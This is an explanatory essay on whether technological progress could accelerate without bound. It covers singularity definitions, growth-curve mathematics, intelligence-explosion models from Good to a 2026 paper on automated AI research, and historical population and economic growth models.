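# The technological singularity and whether scientific progress can accelerate without bound

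## What a technological singularity would be

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-reinforcing technological progress becomes so fast that past trends are no longer a guide to the future. Better technology makes it easier to produce still better technology, so progress may speed itself up, and if this feedback is strong enough, the pace may grow beyond any limit. Whether this could happen is partly a question of evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because people use "singularity" for several distinct claims and often treat accelerating, exponential and unbounded growth as the same thing.

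### Where the word comes from

Discussions of the singularity usually start with an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's single sentence on the subject does not mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function may go to infinity there, but it does not have to. At an essential singularity, it has no limit, finite or infinite.

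In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself. Good, a statistician, called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His passage on the explosion does not specify how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build, and nearly all of the later debate depends on those two quantities.

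Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the two ideas and popularized the word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He read Ulam's sentence as a remark about ordinary progress going very fast, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of technical riches.

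### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, most of which fall into three groups: machines that improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence, a horizon past which prediction fails, and ever-faster change in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn much the same division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), adding that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every eighteen months, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That person would be forecasting beyond the supposed horizon, and also assuming that the old pace continues after an event that should disrupt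 it.

Which of these claims entail unbounded progress? On inspection, hardly any.

The claim about self-improving machines concerns what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which help build theirs. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the phrase broadly enough to include loops whose gains soon shrink to nothing, and rightly so, since a loop can be real but weak. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were a half instead, one improvement would lead to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, and the whole chain would add up to two improvements and stop. Even the strong version is bounded, because Yudkowsky expects improvement to continue only until it reaches physical limits,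 though these may lie very far above human intelligence.

Writers today also distinguish intelligence explosions by what the machines would have to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a software explosion, which needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs better chip production as well. These distinctions do not determine how far the improvement would go.

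The prediction horizon is a claim about what people can know, and it implies nothing about growth. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. If that is right, machines could overtake human intelligence once, improve no further, and leave the future just as hard to foresee. They could also overtake it without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. Observers notice little for a long time, then experience a sudden leap as it crosses the rather narrow human range, although the rate has not changed.

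The broadest claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so each century brings more of it than the last. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. If the claim only describes the past, it doesn't imply that the acceleration will continue. If it forecasts exponential growth forever, it implies progress without a ceiling, but not progress that becomes infinite at some date. Some writers have used "singularity" for nearly the opposite idea, the moment when change is fastest and begins to slow. Only one of Sandberg's nine meanings, which he labels "infinite progress", has the rate of progress becoming infinite in finite time, and he remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

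### Four ways to grow

Progress accelerates when each year adds more than the year before. It is exponential when it grows by a constant percentage per period, which keeps the doubling time constant. It is unbounded when it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Progress can be unbounded without accelerating, as when a quantity gains one unit every year. It can also accelerate for a time and still be bounded. For example, a colony of bacteria in a dish grows faster and faster at first, but the dish limits how large it can get.

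Suppose an index of technology, x, stands at 1 today and is rising by 0.1 a year. Its future path depends on how that rate of increase changes as x rises.

If the rate does not change as the level rises, growth is linear, and the index is 1 + 0.1t after t years. If the rate stays proportional to the level, growth is exponential. A bank account at fixed interest grows this way because the interest is proportional to the balance. With continuous compounding, the index is e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718, and it doubles every 6.9 years as long as the rate stays proportional to the level.

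In hyperbolic growth, the rate of increase responds more strongly to the current level than it does in exponential growth. If an index x grows by 0.1x² per year, its percentage growth rate rises with its level, from 10% a year when the index is 1 to 20% at 2 and 100% at 10. Starting from 1, the index follows 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without bound as year 10 approaches because the denominator falls to zero.

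The logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate depends on both the level reached and how far it is from the ceiling. Sandberg gives the example of a universe with a finite stock of useful facts, in which each discovery helps with the next but leaves fewer to find. The table uses an arbitrary ceiling of 10 and a constant of 1/90, which makes the curve start at the same rate as the others, 0.1.

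| Curve | Rate of increase per year | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 6 |
| Exponential | 0.1x | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.1x² | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Logistic (ceiling 10) | x(10 − x)/90 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 9.7 |

At year 5 the exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in most measures of technology. By year 50 the exponential is fifteen times the logistic. So a good exponential fit to early data is weak evidence that growth has no ceiling.

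Unlike the exponential, the hyperbola takes less time to double at each step. It takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 years to reach 4, then 1.25 years to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the infinite series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... sums to exactly 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The date at which a growth formula reaches infinity is its finite-time singularity, here year 10. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who is sceptical of the singularity, likewise writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero.

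Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind of it. Ord stresses that a curve can outgrow every exponential and still have a finite value on every date. One such curve, with the same starting point and initial rate as the others, has a percentage rate that grows exponentially, from 10% a year at the start to 27% a year at year 10. The index is then about 5.6, roughly twice the exponential's value. Showing that progress is super-exponential is therefore not enough to show that it has a singularity, even in theory.

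### Why an exponential never takes off

Exponential curves do not have knees. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) correctly points out that they only appear to have them because of the way people draw them. Popular accounts often describe exponential growth as slow for years and then suddenly explosive. Kurzweil has written of the "knee of the curve", beyond which growth turns explosive, and Vinge's essay contains the phrase "an exponential runaway".

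On a fifty-year chart, the exponential from the table looks almost flat before it sweeps upward, passing a tenth of its final height at about year 27. On a hundred-year chart of the same curve, year 50, the end of the first chart, sits at less than 1% of the new final height, in what looks like the flat part, and the curve does not pass a tenth of that height until year 77. On a chart of any length, the apparent bend comes about 23 years before the right-hand edge, because moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same number, e^(0.1s), so the curve leading up to one date is a scaled copy of the curve leading up to any other. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued against Kurzweil's charts in his online book The Technium that the moment of apparent take-off on an exponential is always "just about now".

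The yearly additions in exponential growth still get larger and eventually exceed any fixed amount. But the formula contains no date at which the character of the growth changes, so nobody can read such a date off an exponential trend. To get one, a forecaster has to add something else, such as a threshold that matters for outside reasons (the computing power of a human brain, say), and find the year in which the trend crosses it. The hyperbola and the logistic curve do contain special dates. In the example, the hyperbola's is year 10, and the logistic curve's is just before year 20, when it is halfway to its ceiling and stops accelerating.

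### A singularity in a formula and one in the world

After year 10 the hyperbolic formula gives negative levels of technology, which make no sense, and the infinite level it gives at year 10 is no more believable. The singularity is a property of the formula, and whether anything in the world corresponds to it is a separate question. The people who build these models mostly know this. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Replying to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said that his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not a point of infinity. Vinge (2005) said in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

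The modellers claim that a hyperbola can fit a long stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives before it fails. Suppose the true ceiling in the worked example is a million. The hyperbola could then be very nearly right until the index reached 100,000, a rise of five orders of magnitude, and break down only in the final hour before year 10. By then it would have correctly described almost all the technological progress that mattered.

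By the same arithmetic, when the index reaches 100,000, the curve is 53 minutes from the singularity, and the index must double within the next 26. No process that involves training a model or building a factory is that fast, so actual growth would probably fall below the hyperbola well before the index came near a ceiling of 100,000. When that happens depends on how short each cycle of the loop can become.

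The impossibility of infinite progress therefore refutes very little. Sandberg complains that the mathematical sense of "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also quotes growth theorists who reject any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and he answers that a highly simplified model can describe the present or the near future without holding for all time. An exponential stays finite at every date, so it meets the theorists' requirement, but it may not hold for all time either. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only as the cube of elapsed time, so any exponential growth that needs material resources must eventually outgrow that volume. Economists still sensibly use exponentials over the range where they fit.

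The disagreement is about how the rate of progress will change before it reaches whatever limits exist. Those who follow Good expect machines that design better machines to make progress faster than any exponential, at least for a time. Others argue from the long-run record that growth has been speeding up for most of human history and may well continue to. A third group thinks that discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out, and that today's rapid growth will turn out to be the lower half of a logistic curve. A fourth accepts that some parts of research may become extremely fast, but expects the slow parts, such as experiments that can't be sped up, to hold back the rest.

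## The case from machines that improve themselves

Good's 1965 argument has two premises: an ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of them. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good inferred directly from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

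The step to better machines is hard to fault. If the first machine is the best that people can build, then any machine better than people can build is also better than the first. The step from there to an explosion is the problem because, as Ord points out, Good takes for granted that the process repeats, with the second machine designing a third and so on. This requires "better" to mean better at designing machines, since a machine that was better only at chess or chemistry would be no better at designing its successor.

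Even in an endless series of machines, each better than the last, the total improvement may be small. Suppose the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third is 5% more capable than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. No machine is then ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every generation gains 10% instead, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as capable as the first machine. Because Good left the two quantities open, his argument depends on an unstated premise that each machine can make a large enough further improvement, and soon enough. Later defenders of the argument have mostly tried to supply that premise.

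### How quickly the loop could turn

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, modeled the self-improvement loop quantitatively. He assumed that the price of computing halves about every four years when a fixed community of human computer scientists does the research. Once AI researchers equal the humans in number, the research workforce has doubled and the price halves in two years.

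In a simplified version of the model, each time the price halves, the number of researchers doubles, so the next halving takes half as long. The steps take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4 years. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, repeats a popular form of the same idea, in which computing speed doubles every two years *of work*. Researchers who run on the computers finish two years of work in one calendar year after the first doubling, and in six months after the second.

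Solomonoff's own equations are less tidy, because somebody has to buy the machines. He let c stand for the size of the research community, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on AI researchers, with c and x both equal to 1 at the start:

- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows by whatever the year's spending will buy.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is 0.1733, which gives a doubling every four years when c stays at 1.

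Together these give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because c is squared, the growth is hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, this takes a little over four and a half years. The timing is surprisingly insensitive to the budget. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

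Solomonoff guessed that hardware matching a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but he expected the price to fall to 100 million after forty years. Someone spending ten million a year from that point would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought a hundredfold growth in those years very likely. He also thought that enlarging one machine would help more than adding separate researchers, because the parts of a single mind communicate far better than colleagues do.

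He knew that the weakest part of his model was its assumption that each unit of research would keep making computing cheaper by a steady percentage. That had happened so far only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

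The roboticist Hans Moravec examined whether a weaker feedback loop would still produce a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts from the strong assumption that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed goes to infinity at a finite date. Moravec called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and weakened it step by step. The equations still produced a singularity when total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth fell back to an exponential only when total computing power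 was simply proportional to knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced this to a rule about exponents. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to a power of x, any exponent even slightly above 1 produces a singularity. This strengthens the case, because the loop can be far weaker than Solomonoff's. But a weak loop can put the singularity very far off. The hyperbola in the earlier worked example, growing by 0.1x² a year, reaches infinity in year 10. With an exponent of 1.1 it does so in year 100, and with 1.01 in year 1,000. In the last case the index passes 10³⁰ by year 500, so growth would almost certainly meet some physical limit long before the singularity.

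Moravec had weakened the link from knowledge to computing power. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, who had worked out similar mathematics himself, questioned the reverse link. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. These losses can determine whether growth reaches a singularity or stays exponential. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge but research output grows only as the square root of computing power, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

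### Does more intelligence bring better design?

Both men assumed that more computing would produce more research. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) took up the question Good had left open, whether a more intelligent designer produces a correspondingly more intelligent design. He did not require infinite growth, and used "singularity" for Good's explosion whether or not the machines speed up or any quantity diverges.

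Chalmers's argument has three premises, each of which assumes that nothing stops the process. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, AI above the human level will soon follow. The third is that if there is AI above the human level, it will soon lead to superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The third premise contains Good's loop, and Chalmers supported it with what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems".

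If that is true, it supplies the missing premise. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers is 10% better at design, so its successor gains another 10%, as does each later generation. Intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential, without a singularity, but it would still be enough for Chalmers's conclusion if the generations were short.

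Chalmers supported the thesis by pointing to human designers. He thought the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but the gap between what they designed was the difference "between a computer and nothing of importance". If small differences in designers produce such large differences in designs, a 10% gain might well lead to a next gain of more than 10%.

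Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that a comparison at a single moment cannot support a claim about a long run of improvements. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held in Turing's day and still deny that it will continue to hold. Turing's day is also about the most favourable moment to choose, since the easy discoveries in computing had yet to be made. The objection is sound, because the two series above, one with gains that stay at 10% and one with gains that halve each time, have the same first step. An observer who saw only that step could not tell them apart.

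Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability, but then the example would no longer support it. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the computer is a good reason to think that Turing's design ability was far above average, not slightly above it. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence, though they do not show that it is false.

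The phrase "10% more intelligent" also has no settled meaning. A Princeton CITP post on Good's argument uses computer chess as a test. From the 1980s onwards, computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially, while the best programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so the linear rise in rating was also an exponential rise in odds. Whether gains in ability keep pace with the inputs therefore depends on which scale is the natural one to use, and nobody has agreed on a scale for intelligence in general.

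### How much effort each improvement costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tried to get round this by breaking the rate of progress into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimisation power needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I increases at a rate proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

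Bostrom used Moore's law to argue for the second case. If a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, equal effort produces ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. If the system then starts working on its own improvement, at first contributing as much as the humans, and they carry on as before, the rate of change is proportional to I(1 + I). By Bostrom's figures, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and reaches infinity at month 18. Moravec had derived the same equation in 1999 from the case he considered most realistic, in which people work at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them. Bostrom, Moravec and Solomonoff all assume that a constant research effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement.

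Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and finds some of them plausible but modest. A computer emulation of a human brain would allow some quick early improvements, an AI could read the Library of Congress, and people could run it on better hardware. But no one has shown that such gains would be large enough or last long enough. He thinks two other reasons restate the hope without giving evidence for it: that a single clever insight in software might be all that is missing, and that AI might switch to a more powerful way of thinking.

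That leaves Moore's law, which Thorstad says Bostrom misread in two ways. First, Bostrom treated growth in capacity as growth in intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Second, he treated research effort as constant, but economists have found that keeping Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in effort. Thorstad argues that with these corrections, Bostrom's model would not even give exponential growth.

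The point about effort does less damage than he supposes. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied capacity about three-million-fold, while effort rose eighteenfold. The effort needed for one more unit of capacity, which is what recalcitrance means, therefore fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. It fell roughly as I to the power −0.8, where Bostrom had assumed −1. If a closed loop ran on those terms, its rate of growth would go as I to the power 1.8, and by Moravec's rule that still ends in a singularity, only a later one. (The historical figure counts spending on equipment as well as on people, so a loop that added only researchers would be weaker than this.)

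So Thorstad's other correction matters more. If exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in each machine's intelligence, a designer that depends on its own intelligence would improve far too slowly to keep the loop going. But extra computing can increase the number of machines as well as the intelligence of each one.

### Researchers who can be copied

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems that could do the work of expert AI researchers would be enough to start one, even if they didn't surpass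 every human at everything.

As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and the loop repeats. The argument focuses on software because the loop is much shorter there. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas Solomonoff's loop depended on new chips, which typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

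The first part is powerful because AI systems can be copied. Only thousands of people do research at the frontier of AI today, but AI systems "can be copied and run in parallel", according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Chan and colleagues estimate how many a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems produce roughly half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million.

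The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It also counts all of the company's capacity for running AI, though in practice the company needs some of it to serve paying customers. Even so, cutting the lowest figure by 90% would leave 200,000 researchers, many times the present number.

What that workforce would achieve is much less certain. The authors suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is likely true, but where extra researchers add less and less, losing nine tenths of them does more harm than a tenfold increase does good.

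In the second part of the loop, better software makes the workforce grow. If researchers find a way to run the same AI system on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The new argument therefore avoids Thorstad's worry about intelligence per machine, because the number of researchers can double without any of them becoming cleverer. Ord observes that models built this way describe a "labour explosion", because they track how much computing power AI needs to run and not how intelligent it is. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves smarter.

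Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists express this as the returns to research, r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Using averages from these data, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, roughly the present pace, the second about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

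This is the same kind of series as the one from Solomonoff's model, but each step is about three quarters as long as the last, instead of half. If it continued forever, it would reach infinity in about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. The paper does not extend it that far, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast.

They also concede a good deal about the stretch before that:

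- **Diminishing returns.** They think the evidence suggests that these would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends well below 1. Computing power was also growing fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may really have come from more computing.
- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to run AI systems. If experiments must grow in step with the largest AI systems, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion, and nobody knows whether they must. Data might also run short, though less so in AI research, where a system can quickly test its own changes, than in a field such as biology.
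- **Tasks that resist automation.** Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation could overcome them, but that result covers improvements in hardware as well as software. There is no good evidence on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow things down.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. The authors have no direct evidence on how far this would hold progress back.

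The slow processes seem to be a particular problem for the 17-month calculation. By its ninth doubling, software quality has to double in about two weeks, a small fraction of the time one such training run takes now. The authors mention possible ways around this, such as improving the same AI system repeatedly after its initial training or finding methods that need less training, but they do not claim to know how far these would go.

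They find a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, but say that AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Much of the information needed to settle the question, such as how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, is available only inside those companies. They do not expect the acceleration to last, because computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and they say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

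## The case from long-run growth

Another argument for accelerating progress is based on history and assumes nothing about AI. As population and output have become larger, they have grown faster. If growth has been speeding itself up for ten thousand years, it may continue to do so, depending on what caused the pattern and whether that cause is still at work.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found a formula that matched them with a typical error of about 7%:

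population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets reaches zero in mid-November 2026, when the population predicted by the formula becomes infinite. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, with population growing at a rate proportional to roughly its square.

The authors argued that humans differ from fruit flies in a bottle. Flies compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at feeding itself and overcoming hazards. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Later modellers have mostly taken the exact date as a joke, but the curve did fit the population data.

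The table compares the formula with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

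For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a follow-up paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population began to fall behind around 1993, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, which is so close to the actual population that whether it was still ahead depends on the estimate used.

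The formula's growth rate became too high before its population figure did. The annual rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7% in 1968 and passes 2.1% around 1980. The world's actual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). From about 1980, the formula required faster growth than the world has ever had, though the actual population stayed above the formula's figure for about another thirteen years. By the start of 2026, the formula's figure was too high by a factor of about 25. The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years, but even the latest date in that range would give nearly 29 billion people at the start of 2026.

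Population growth slowed because birth rates fell as incomes rose. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that stopping population growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. Some governments tried to force it down, but in most of the world richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer children.

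The authors had also tried to show how reliable the date was. They wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The test is circular because it measures each forecast against the formula's own date. All of the forecasts also assume that the cause of the acceleration will persist, so their agreement could not have shown that the acceleration was about to stop.

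The date has now passed. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) described the model as exponential, but exponential growth of 2% a year from 1960 would have brought the population to only about 11 billion by 2026.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, supplied a mechanism that could produce such a curve. His basic model has four steps:

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less.
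2. Population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, as Malthus thought. Better technology therefore leads to more people and leaves them no richer. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas for everyone, and A grows at a percentage rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
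4. Together these make population grow at a percentage rate of g × p ÷ (1 − α), which is proportional to population itself. That is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Over the whole record, annual growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. This slope would have been zero if growth had been exponential. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave long periods more weight. The slope hardly changed with that weighting, or when he left out everything before 200 BC.

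His other test uses a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster technologically.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
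| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 120.

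This is good evidence that population size matters, though there are only five regions, and the larger ones also had other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

His fuller model also explains why hyperbolic growth had to end. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per head starts to rise. At high incomes, people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on education. The number of potential inventors then grows more slowly.

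Technological growth after that depends on how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. If it helps less than proportionally, technology eventually grows at a constant multiple of the population growth rate. In Kremer's illustration, population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2%. The same mechanism can therefore produce hyperbolic growth for most of history and exponential growth today. If population stopped growing, exponential technological growth would gradually end too.

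### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Population became a worse measure of human capacity once extra output began to raise incomes. Later work therefore uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a few jumps in the growth rate describe the world economy's history better than a smooth hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each growing exponentially with its own doubling time. In the model he preferred in a May 2000 revision, the doubling times were about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth accelerates only when a faster-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to dominate the rest. The model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.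 It also had many more adjustable constants, so some of that advantage was to be expected.

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between one and three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson gives the doubling time in days and writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within the next century.

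A forecast based on two or three past transitions deserves at most the confidence that so few cases can support. Hanson's estimate of the doubling time for the industrial economy is also doubtful. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his model treated this as part of a slow transition towards doubling every 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

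Roodman returned to the smooth curve but added chance. His main series runs from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each, to 2019, when world product was $73.6 trillion. He assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and that random shocks raise or lower it at every moment. Because the effects of shocks persist, a plague in one simulated history can delay an invention by a thousand years. His preferred estimate, in the technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is that the self-reinforcing part of growth becomes about 46% faster each time the economy doubles.

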